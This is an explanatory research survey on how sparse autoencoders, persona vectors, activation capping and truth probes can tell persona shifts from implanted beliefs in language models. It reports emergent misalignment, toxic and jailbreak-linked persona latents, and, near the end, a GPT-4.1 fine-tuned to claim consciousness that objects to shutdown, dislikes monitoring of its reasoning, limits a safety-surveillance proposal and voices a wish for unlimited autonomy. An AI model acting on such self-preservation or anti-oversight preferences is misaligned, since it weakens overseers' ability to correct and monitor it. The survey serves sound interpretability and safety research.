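A change of character that a misalignment test misses may still leave a trace in the model's activations. If researchers could find and suppress that trace, they could see whether the model went back to sentencing the reformed killer to ten years. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have found and suppressed such traces for emergent misalignment. They were not studying metaphysical beliefs, so using their method on belief implants is an extrapolation.

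### Breaking activations into features

At each layer, a model's activations for a token are a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Directions in this space often correspond to something we can name, such as sarcasm or French text, while single numbers usually don't because the list represents many more concepts than it has numbers.

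A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the standard equations for activations x:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a much longer list, f(x), and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, also called a latent, and each latent has its own direction, stored in W_dec. The decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

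‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The squared term penalises a poor approximation, the sum penalises many latents being active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Latents come without names, so researchers name each one by reading the texts that activate it most, or by changing its strength and seeing how the model's writing changes.

Model diffing means comparing a model's internals before and after training. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run both versions on the same prompts, average each latent's strength in each version, and subtract the earlier average from the later one. If a sarcasm latent averages 0.2 before training and 0.9 after, it has risen by 0.7.

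### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They used pretraining text because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most.

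A rise in a latent's activation shows only that the latent accompanies misalignment. To find out which latents help cause it, they used steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. They chose the ten latents with the strongest effects. Steering the original GPT-4o towards any of these made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from them reduced misalignment.

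The strongest latent was the toxic persona latent. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. When the researchers steered GPT-4o towards it, the model answered like a comically evil character.

Many of the other latents involve sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did lead to factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched a single latent, so even this well-studied persona shift involved a mixture of characters.

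The rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, across all the kinds of training data in the comparison. The latent had already risen when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test. So we can use a latent to detect a change of character that a standard set of questions misses, which is what we need for the lenient determinist.

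Wang and colleagues warn that theirs was a relatively easy case. They already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, a judge model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was short. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But they didn't establish whether they could have identified the important latents without a test for misalignment. For a belief implant, researchers would also need some independent sign that the model had taken on the determinist persona, such as his views on religious schooling.

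### Steering four open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis in August 2026 on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared models trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject matter.

Most of the 200 latents that rose or fell most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like prompt structure. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. The researchers picked around 30 promising latents per model and steered the well-behaved models with them. About a fifth caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, is active on attempts to turn an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" one. Steering with it made 62 per cent of answers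 misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Steering with the strongest latent in Qwen made only 16 per cent of answers misaligned.

Steering can push a latent much further than training did, so the 62 per cent shows what the latent can do but not how much of the fine-tuned model's misalignment came from it. Suppressing the latent in the fine-tuned model is better evidence. In Gemma 2 9B, steering away from a latent linked to megalomaniacal declarations cut misalignment to about 1 per cent.

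However, the researchers got similar results by strengthening latents that had weakened. Strengthening a latent for the assistant describing its role cut misalignment in one Llama model from 23 to 2 per cent. Strengthening one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it in one Gemma model from 28 to 1 per cent, though a lack of polite hedging is unlikely to have caused the misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports that strengthening several weakened latents re-aligned models. An intervention can therefore remove a behaviour without reversing its cause. In a test on a belief implant, returning a persona to its earlier strength would be safer than pushing it hard in the opposite direction.

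Random disturbance doesn't explain these results. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 latents chosen at random from those that had shifted most. Even at their most effective settings, these latents produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the latents chosen by meaning.

Of the latents that Vetter and colleagues traced to stories about villains, the one behind the 62 per cent result had the clearest link to such characters. The sarcasm latents were active on documents that covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone. Many came from opinionated blogs and fan sites. The models' training data is not public, so the researchers searched a similar collection of web pages. The same kind of search could help interpret a latent that rises after a free-will implant. The latent would probably represent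 a type of person if it were most active on blogs by secular prison reformers, and more likely the topic if it were most active on textbook chapters about causation.

### Measuring characters other than villains

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which let researchers choose a trait in advance instead of searching through latents. As Beckmann and Butlin describe the method, a model is prompted to show a trait and then to suppress it, and the vector is the difference in its average activations:

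persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure can run automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and hallucination, but also made vectors for traits such as optimism and humour. Researchers could try to make vectors for piety or leniency in the same way.

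A persona vector usually combines several features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors with the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns a common set of features for two models. The highest cosine similarity between any feature and any persona vector was 0.38, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The evil vector combined features for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompts. Suppressing one feature may therefore leave much of a persona in place.

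Both methods require some idea of which character to look for. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, offer a more general measure. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and defined the axis as

assistant axis = average for the default assistant − average over all the roles

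Reviewers and consultants are near the assistant's end of the axis, and bards, ghosts and prophets are near the other end. A model's position on the axis shows how far it has moved from its usual character, but not which character it has moved towards. In one model, angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon role made harmful answers much more common.

The axis would probably detect some pious personas, because when Lu and colleagues steered pretrained models towards the assistant's end, the models became less likely to describe themselves as having a spiritual or religious purpose. It might not detect the persona of a lenient determinist who talks like a consultant.

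The topic of conversation also affects a model's position on the axis. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in that position, and philosophical conversations about AI moved models far from the assistant persona even without an implanted belief. Researchers therefore have to ask every model the same questions. Otherwise, a model with an implanted belief about AI consciousness might seem to have changed persona only because it was talking about consciousness.

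Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which keeps a model from moving too far along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

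### Running the test on a belief implant

Researchers could easily get the direction for the lenient determinist persona wrong. If they subtract a conventional juror's activations from a determinist's, the resulting direction will contain the denial of free will as well as the character. Suppressing it could remove both, in which case they couldn't tell which had lowered the sentence.

It would be better to use four characters. Two are lenient reformers, one who denies free will and one who accepts it. The other two are stern traditionalists who differ in the same way. Researchers can then calculate separate directions:

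persona direction = average of both reformers − average of both traditionalists

belief direction = average of both deniers − average of both accepters

If the model represents the belief the same way in both kinds of character, the belief cancels out of the persona direction. The characters should answer questions about everyday matters, so that the persona direction doesn't just reflect opinions on punishment.

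The test on the implanted models would go as follows:

1. Ask the original, control and target models the same moral questions, and record their positions on the persona direction. Do this just before the answer begins, because the words of a lenient answer could themselves move the activations towards leniency.
2. Check whether the target model has moved further towards the reformer than the control model has.
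3. Ask the questions again while holding the target model, on each question, at the control model's position on the persona direction.
4. Check that the target model still denies free will on questions with no moral content, and that its general abilities haven't suffered.
5. Repeat the procedure with several random directions, changing the activations by the same amount.
6. Calculate how much of the moral shift remains.

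To hold the model in place, researchers can use a variation on capping, where c is the control model's position:

h ← h + (c − ⟨h, v⟩) v

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 72 per cent of the control model's answers and 45 per cent of the target's agreed that the reformed killer should serve ten more years, a difference of −27 points. Suppose the target's figure rises to 51 per cent when the researchers suppress the persona direction. The difference is now −21 points:

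share remaining = −21 / −27 ≈ 78 per cent

If random directions leave about 97 per cent of the difference, the reformer's persona probably accounts for around a fifth of it. The rest could come from the belief or from parts of the persona that the direction doesn't capture.

Researchers could also run the test in reverse by shifting the original model towards the reformer persona by the amount they measured in the target. If the model then recommended five years while still accepting free will, the persona would be enough to produce the shorter sentence. This result could differ from the suppression result, for the same reason that restoring an old belief and adding a new one can have different effects.

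| Persona direction in the target, compared with the control | Moral shift after suppression | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mostly disappears | The persona helped cause the shift, if the model still denies free will |
| Higher | Mostly remains | The persona changed, but the belief or another part of the character caused the shift |
| About the same | Mostly remains | This persona was not the cause, which leaves the belief or a persona nobody measured |
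| About the same | Mostly disappears | The suppression has a side effect, or the direction contains something other than persona |

The top row also covers the case where a persona then reasons from the belief, because removing the persona would also remove its reasoning. If suppressing the persona features stops the model from denying free will, the test can't distinguish between the two routes.

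### Gentle personas, mixed directions and side effects

Researchers were trying to explain harmful answers, so most of the persona latents they have studied closely mark villains, jailbreaks or sarcasm. A model that had become pious or gentle could have normal readings on all of them. Some researchers have looked for other characters. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) used the same diffing method to look for a safety-oriented persona in a model fine-tuned on descriptions of threatening images.

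In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary characters directly. They had a small Gemma model play a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and recorded its latents mainly at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's. All four characters kept a core of the latents associated with the assistant. They differed, mostly in later layers, in latents for tone, such as formal or childlike speech, and for concepts, such as teaching or animals. A lenient determinist may therefore differ from the assistant in latents for a slightly warmer tone and for philosophy. The same latents might become active in an unchanged assistant that had read a lot of philosophy.

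Fine-tuning makes this worse because it leaves traces of its topic even where the topic is irrelevant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. The researchers compared activations before and after training on the first five tokens of random web pages. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model bring up cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist. Similarly, a model trained on documents about free will might show more activity in philosophical latents even when grading an essay. A control implant that affirms free will is a better comparison than one about baking because it shares the topic. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces,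 though it sometimes weakened what the model was meant to learn.

Even a carefully constructed persona direction may overlap with the belief direction. If the cosine between them is c, removing the persona direction leaves √(1 − c²) of the belief direction's length. This is 80 per cent for a cosine of 0.6 but only 44 per cent for a cosine of 0.9, which would make the test nearly useless.

Checking for overlap with moral directions one at a time may not be enough. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a direction for the assistant's voice in OLMo-3. It was nearly unrelated to each moral direction (average cosine 0.085 in the finished model), but its overlap with a three-dimensional space built from moral content was 0.51, almost as high as for moral directions themselves. Suppressing a persona could therefore change moral judgement directly, and that change would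 not be evidence about the implant.

Steering a feature can also change behaviour unrelated to that feature's label. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested a direction that made 14 models more likely to classify things as moral matters. When the researchers added it during judgements, the models evaluated non-moral items more negatively too. If suppressing the reformer persona made a model harsher about everything, including weak essays, a longer sentence for the killer would not be evidence that the persona had caused the shorter one. Researchers should therefore include questions that neither the belief nor the persona ought to affect.

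A persona may also have no single direction to suppress. Lu and colleagues think that the assistant persona is probably not fully linear, and that the weights probably encode some of it in ways that don't appear explicitly in the activations. So if a shift remains after suppression, the persona may remain too.

### Whether anyone has run the test

No published study seems to have run this test on a model with an implanted metaphysical belief. The closest implant is in *Consciousness Cluster*, where Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to say it is conscious. Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4.1's activations. They could inspect those of Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, open models in the same study, but *When AI Says It Feels* reports that the training had smaller effects on these two models.

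Kumar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with beliefs about people's motives. Most of the differences in trust remained when they kept their models near the usual assistant persona. This is evidence against a large departure from that persona as the cause, but a cynical assistant might be at the same position on the axis as a trusting one.

Beckmann and Butlin tried something similar on metaphysical and moral questions together, but changed the model through conversation instead of an implant. They took a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had gradually come to speak as a conscious being, and shifted its stored activations for its own earlier replies by about 15 per cent towards the assistant. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. Its average score on 12 further questions about experience,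 AI morality and safety fell from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious character).

When the researchers changed the persona, the model's claim to be conscious and the answers that went with it weakened together. The experiment was small, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary. Its results also don't show whether the moral answers changed because the persona changed or because the model no longer claimed to be conscious. To find out, researchers would have to restore the assistant's persona while keeping the claim to be conscious, and then ask the moral questions again.

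## Playing a believer and representing the belief as true

Activations can also show whether a model treats a claim as true. A model playing a lenient determinist might say that nobody has free will while still representing the claim as false. The shorter prison sentence it gives the reformed killer would then be part of playing the character. Sturgeon and colleagues looked for this mismatch in models playing historical characters with outdated beliefs. Their study covers personas and mostly factual claims, so it gives only indirect evidence about implanted metaphysical beliefs.

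### Reading truth from activations

To make a truth probe, researchers give a model statements that they know to be true or false and record its activations at the end of each one. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, and w gives the direction that best separates true from false. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true and 800 false statements of simple fact. The raw scores have no natural unit and depend partly on formatting, so the researchers rescaled them:

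calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

After calibration, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If false statements have an average raw score of −2 and true ones average 3, a claim with a raw score of −1 has a calibrated score of 0.2. The lift is how much a claim's calibrated score rises after an intervention. Fine-tuning can change which direction separates true from false, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

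### Falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the researchers had Claude write 120 false statements that the persona would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. A model that had taken on Darwin's beliefs should represent mainly the first set as more true than before, whereas a model that had simply become more credulous should do so for both sets.

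Sturgeon and colleagues produced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life appeared in the prompt, without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- A longer procedure called Open Character Training tried to make the character the model's own.

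The first and third methods made the model identify as the character at least 98 per cent of the time. The biographical answers did so about half the time, mostly for famous people.

The researchers adapted two behavioural tests from Slocum and colleagues' work on belief depth. Each conversation began as if the model had asserted a false claim. In one test, the user then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", and in the other, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. A judge model recorded whether the model defended the claim or reasoned from it.

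### Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed this procedure in *Open Character Training* to give assistants lasting characters, such as sarcastic or loving ones. It starts with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the character. A teacher model answers prompts in that character, and the researchers train the student model to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones. They then train the student on 10,000 reflections it writes about itself and 2,000 conversations it has with itself.

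The researchers tested models with 4 to 8 billion weights. When told to drop any role-play, the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models that had only a system prompt. In another test, the original assistant gave the first answer and the trained model had to continue. The researchers then used a classifier to identify the character. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.79 when the researchers left the self-written texts out of training.

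This training can implant beliefs as well as style. The self-reflection prompts include a request for a biography covering the model's "character, beliefs, and values", and the constitutions Sturgeon and colleagues wrote described each character's worldview. If the method makes a character's falsehoods look truer, direct training on the character's beliefs could be the cause.

### Ordinary role-play changes little

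Sturgeon and colleagues compared the personas with emergent misalignment, which they produced by training Llama on bad medical advice. The table shows their main results for that model.

| Training | Rise towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

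The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two use falsehoods that the persona would accept, and the 0.12 is their rise relative to falsehoods the persona would reject. The 0.28 averages two kinds of harmful falsehood, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the percentages beside it cover 13 kinds of claim. A smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, showed the same order on the probe, with rises of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

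Models given ordinary persona fine-tuning played their characters fluently but showed little commitment to the characters' false beliefs. They defended 65 per cent of the true statements their character would have accepted, but only 14 per cent of the false ones. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character, as Darwin might have conceded that he was wrong about the aether. So the 14 per cent figure doesn't mean that the persona collapsed under questioning.

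The character still had some effect. The models defended only 0.5 per cent of the falsehoods that their character would have rejected. Prompts and biographical answers also lowered the probe's scores less for falsehoods the character would accept than for those it would reject. Part of this difference came from historical context in general. On the raw scale, the difference was 0.88 with facts from the character's own life, 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives and about 0.35 with encyclopaedia facts.

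The type of prompt may explain why these results differ from Slocum and colleagues' finding that probes usually classify claims implanted by a prompt as true. Their prompts argued for a particular fact, whereas a persona prompt specifies who is speaking and leaves the model to work out what that person would think. A prompt such as "you are a lenient determinist" may therefore implant less belief than one that sets out the case against free will.

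### Emergent misalignment looks more like belief

Emergent misalignment moved harmful falsehoods much further towards "true" on the probe than playing a historical character moved that character's falsehoods. The probe score rose by 0.29 for denials of atrocities, but by only 0.01 for simple false statements about geography. We might have expected emergent misalignment to resemble role-play on the probe, because researchers often explain it as a persona shift.

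Bad medical advice does not imply that the Holocaust didn't happen. But training the model on that advice could have made a malicious character more likely, and that character's opinions could then have affected what the model represented as true. Since a persona shift could change beliefs in this way, a changed belief isn't evidence against a persona shift.

It may be more useful to distinguish a role that the assistant plays from a change in the assistant itself. Maiya and colleagues make a similar distinction between an assistant that role-plays and a model that plays the assistant. When the assistant plays Darwin, it can keep its knowledge of modern physics. If training changes the assistant's own character, a more truthful character need not remain behind the performance. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent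 misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview.

The persona's system prompt may have contributed. The researchers kept it in place when they tested the fine-tuned characters, so it still instructed those models to play a character. The misaligned models needed no such prompt. The amount of training explains less. In one check, the researchers trained Llama to be Ada Lovelace on about 7,000 examples, as many as the misaligned model had received. Her accepted falsehoods rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the harmful falsehoods in the misaligned model, and she defended only 3 per cent of them.

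The behavioural results are weaker evidence of belief than the probe. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates on every topic, including false claims about basic facts that the probe still classified as false. The misaligned Llama also defended falsehoods more often than truths (56 versus 35 per cent). We would expect a sincere believer to defend truths at least as firmly, so this looks more like a contrary or dishonest character.

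The model may also have lost some ability to give moderate answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4o, when playing various characters, chose the ends of a moral questionnaire's scale 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 73 per cent after training on insecure code and to 48 per cent after training on secure code. A model that answers in extremes might insist more strongly on a claim when challenged, even if it does not represent the claim as true.

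A truth probe is therefore better at detecting that a model is playing a believer than at showing whether belief or persona caused a moral shift. If a reliable probe still classifies the denial of free will as false, the model probably did not reason from that denial to the five-year sentence. If the probe classifies it as true, either belief or persona could have caused the shift.

### When an implant fails to produce belief

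An implant that changes only what a model asserts may cause a persona shift. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on false answers with no harmful content. When the false answers were in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60 per cent after training on the most absurd ones.

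They then implanted false versions of 12 news events, one at a time, using two sets of training answers. They told the model writing the first set to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second set, they gave the model a description of a coherent world in which the false outcome was real. They removed both prompts before training. All the models trained on the first set asserted the false outcome, but those that still represented the true outcome more strongly, as measured by a truth probe, tended to be more misaligned (correlation 0.96). The second set caused less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 events.

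Sturgeon and colleagues found that a misaligned model represents some harmful falsehoods as truer, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found more misalignment in models that did not believe what they had learned to say. These results are compatible because the first study looked at claims that were absent from the training data, and the second looked at the trained claim itself. Training a model to assert things it represents as false might make it more like a dishonest character who also holds other false or harmful opinions.

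The same could happen with free will. If training made a model deny free will without believing the denial, its moral answers might change because it had become less honest. A developer might see a larger moral shift from a shallow implant than from a deep one. The developer might not be able to predict this from persona measurements on the training data, since the two sets of false answers had similar scores on eight persona vectors, including one for dishonesty. Researchers would need to measure belief in the trained model before interpreting its moral answers.

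Whether a model appears to represent a belief as true can depend on the test used. In the experiments where models were trained on wrong answers to mathematics and other questions, the probe became worse at telling that kind of error from the truth. The same models still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions, so the probe alone would have suggested more belief in the wrong answers than the multiple-choice test did.

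### Does the probe measure belief?

A truth probe may respond to something that usually accompanies truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises the possibility that probes pick up what people commonly believe, or what is true from someone else's perspective. They may also pick up plausibility. After persona fine-tuning, the falsehoods that a character would accept had an average calibrated score of 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. Their score before the training may reflect how reasonable outdated science sounds.

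Sturgeon and colleagues partly answer this objection. They use the rise in each statement's score, which removes the effect of how plausible the statement was at the start. The persona models were also somewhat more likely to defend statements whose scores rose more (correlation 0.15). Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a character would accept from those it would reject. This probe was right 95 per cent of the time, but its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the truth probe was not simply detecting what Darwin would say.

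Changes in the truth direction are harder to interpret. The cosine between the directions before and after training was 0.97 for ordinary persona fine-tuning at one layer, but 0.58 for the misaligned Llama at a later layer. A probe fitted before training might miss a belief that the model now represents differently, and one fitted afterwards might pick up another property that happens to separate the statements used to fit it. When the researchers applied the original probe and scale to the misaligned model, the rise for denials of atrocities was 0.48, compared with 0.29 using the new probe, so the new probe direction did not create the rise.

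The results for Open Character Training depend more on the choice of probe. At the later layer, the accepted falsehoods rose by 0.20 relative to the rejected ones with a new probe, but by only 0.04 with the original. Keeping the original probe's direction but recalculating the averages for true and false statements gave a rise of 0.39. All three numbers are positive, but we can't tell from them how far this training changes what a model believes.

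A conversation can change a probe's reading without any further training of the model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to Gemma 3 27B, as if the model had taken part in it. At first, the model's activations represented denying conscious experience as more factual than claiming it. By the end, this had reversed, while the probe still read basic science facts normally. When the model had to voice both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the reading switched with the role.

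Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, since a lasting belief would not change with every speaker. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. Persona prompts had little effect on Darwin's falsehoods, but here a role changed the probe reading on a metaphysical question. This may be because the model appeared to have made the claims itself, or because the claims were about the model. In either case, researchers should repeat a probe measurement in a new conversation before treating it as evidence of belief.

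### Adapting the method to metaphysical claims

Sturgeon and colleagues excluded religious claims and anything still debatable from their historical falsehoods. Among the claims they used for emergent misalignment, they labelled some moral ones false, such as the claim that torture is a legitimate way to get intelligence. Researchers can't label the denial of free will false in the same way, because philosophers still disagree about it.

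A probe trained on facts may still be useful. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others, which makes it more plausible that a probe could work on metaphysics. But the fictional truths included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", so a high score may only mean that a claim is true within some story. Probes trained on these five kinds also did little better than chance at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user, so they might miss a model that denies free will to please whoever wrote its prompt.

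Researchers could avoid having to decide who is right about free will by measuring which side the model favours:

margin = (average score for denials − average score for affirmations) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated statements

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a measure of this form to compare true and false versions of an event. Suppose the margin for denying free will goes from −0.5 to 1.5 after the target implant, and from −0.5 to −0.3 after a control implant. The target implant then moved the model 1.8 units further towards denial than the control. The statements should include pairs such as "free will is an illusion" and "free will is real", so that the result doesn't depend on words like "nobody".

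The contrast between accepted and rejected falsehoods would also have to change. Researchers could collect other disputed claims that a typical denier of free will is thought to accept or reject, such as that people survive death, and match them on the original model's scores. If the scores for those claims shifted along with the score for the denial of free will, it would be more likely that the model had taken on a new character. As with the tests of belief depth, none of the claims should be about punishment or blame.

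Researchers need to check that the probe works on philosophical language. They could test it on statements with agreed answers, such as "compatibilists think that free will and determinism can both be real". They should also repeat the main measurement with the model speaking as a stern prosecutor who shares the denial, and then with no role, to check that the reading doesn't depend on the reformer's persona.

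The behavioural challenge would also need rewriting. "Many experts disagree" is a good reason to doubt a claim about the aether, but many experts do disagree about free will, so a model could accept the statement without changing its mind. A better challenge would give a specific argument for free will and use the original model's response to an equally strong argument against its own view as the baseline.

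## Models trained or steered to say they are conscious

Some of the most direct tests of how metaphysical claims affect a model's moral answers use the claim that the model is conscious. Researchers have trained some models to make this claim and steered others towards it, then asked them questions with moral content. Because the claim is about the model itself, many of the answers that shift are about how people should treat the model. A model playing a character that wants to survive could give those answers without any moral reasoning.

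### Training GPT-4.1 to claim consciousness

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious or having feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which the assistant says it is an AI that is conscious and has emotions. They then tested 20 preferences that the training text didn't cover, using both single questions and longer conversations run by an automated auditor.

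The strongest shifts concerned self-preservation, autonomy and privacy. The trained model's answers sometimes expressed sadness at the prospect of shutdown, and they included objections to people deleting its weights or changing its persona. Its answers also expressed a wish for more independence and for memory that lasted between conversations, a dislike of people monitoring its written reasoning, and the view that AI models deserve moral consideration. Chua and colleagues saw no clear change in its answers about red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or about wanting a physical body.

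The model's actions also changed. In one task, a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for analysing models' reasoning for safety purposes, and the model sometimes added clauses that limited this surveillance. Chua and colleagues don't call this misaligned, because the user had asked for the model's own contribution and the model didn't hide its intentions.

Only some of these changes are plausible consequences of the belief. If a model already accepts that conscious beings matter morally, and comes to believe that it is conscious, it should conclude that it matters morally. But a being could be conscious and content to follow instructions, so the wish for autonomy needs some further premise. (The original GPT-4.1's views on how to treat a conscious AI correlate with the trained model's preferences, though people disagree about what this means.)

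After similar training, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions, but less. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 expressed several of the same preferences without any fine-tuning, although they said they were unsure whether they were conscious. This is weak evidence that the uncertainty caused the preferences, since Anthropic's training may have produced both.

A system prompt telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects than fine-tuning, mostly in the same directions. Chua and colleagues therefore think the fine-tuned model may also have been playing a conscious AI. However, a model that believed it was conscious might draw on the same ideas about what a conscious AI would want, so the similar pattern doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model was playing a role or believed it was conscious.

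### Toasters, humans and the model's own answers

Chua and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4.1 to say that it was running on a toaster. This is also a claim about itself that GPT-4.1 would not normally make. The toaster copy's behaviour did not differ significantly from the original's, so fine-tuning drift is unlikely to explain the shifts.

They trained another copy to deny being conscious, using short answers in the same format. The original model already denied it, so this control is more useful for measuring the effects of the format than those of an opposite belief.

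The toaster control does less to rule out a persona shift. Science fiction has many conscious AIs with strong views about being switched off, and far fewer that live in toasters. A better control would be a model trained to make a claim that suggests an equally familiar character but has no bearing on moral status, such as that it has travelled back from the future. If that model also objected to shutdown, the likely cause would be a science-fiction persona rather than a belief about consciousness.

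Another possibility is that the model had become more like a human, since humans are conscious and value their lives and privacy. But the trained GPT-4.1 always described itself as an AI when asked, and a copy trained to claim that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently. We would expect some differences even if both copies were reasoning from the same belief, though, because humans have no weights to delete or reasoning logs to monitor.

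In a discussion of the study, a reader suggested that the shifts might depend on the training answers being unlike anything the model would write. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, with the same settings and number of examples, and the shifts became larger. They suspected this was because these answers were longer and contained more about consciousness and emotions.

This follow-up makes it unlikely that an unfamiliar writing style is the cause, but it doesn't separate belief from persona. A longer description of an inner life gives the model both more to reason from and stronger evidence about what character is speaking. The reader had proposed generating the answers by prompting the model to speak as a conscious AI, but training on such answers could teach the model the character it played. Longer answers are also more likely to mention shutdown or privacy, which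 would teach the model the preferences that the researchers want to test.

Chua and colleagues suggest reversing the experiment by training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and then asking whether it is conscious. If it said yes, that would favour the explanation that the model associates the two traits over the explanation that it reasons from the premise that it is conscious. Being conscious may be a reason for someone's privacy to be respected, but it doesn't follow from valuing privacy. This evidence would not be decisive, because a model might infer from its preferences that it has experiences.

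Most of the measurements record what the model says it prefers, which may not predict what it does. The reader who asked about unfamiliar training answers also objected that some confidence intervals rested on only six observations, and that the original model's scores in the automated conversations needed error bars too.

### Preferences without broad misalignment

Chua and colleagues also looked for misaligned behaviour, using emergent misalignment questions, tests of whether the model would refuse tasks, and a benchmark that gives a model opportunities to act against its operators. The trained GPT-4.1 remained helpful, even on tasks it said conflicted with its preferences. They did not see it subvert any task, and it acted on its new preferences only when they explicitly invited it to.

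The exception was that the model sometimes talked about wanting unlimited autonomy. This happened in only one of ten prompt settings, and the model said it wanted the autonomy to keep assisting users. Chua and colleagues don't regard this as clear, broad misalignment, but they think it could cause problems in future.

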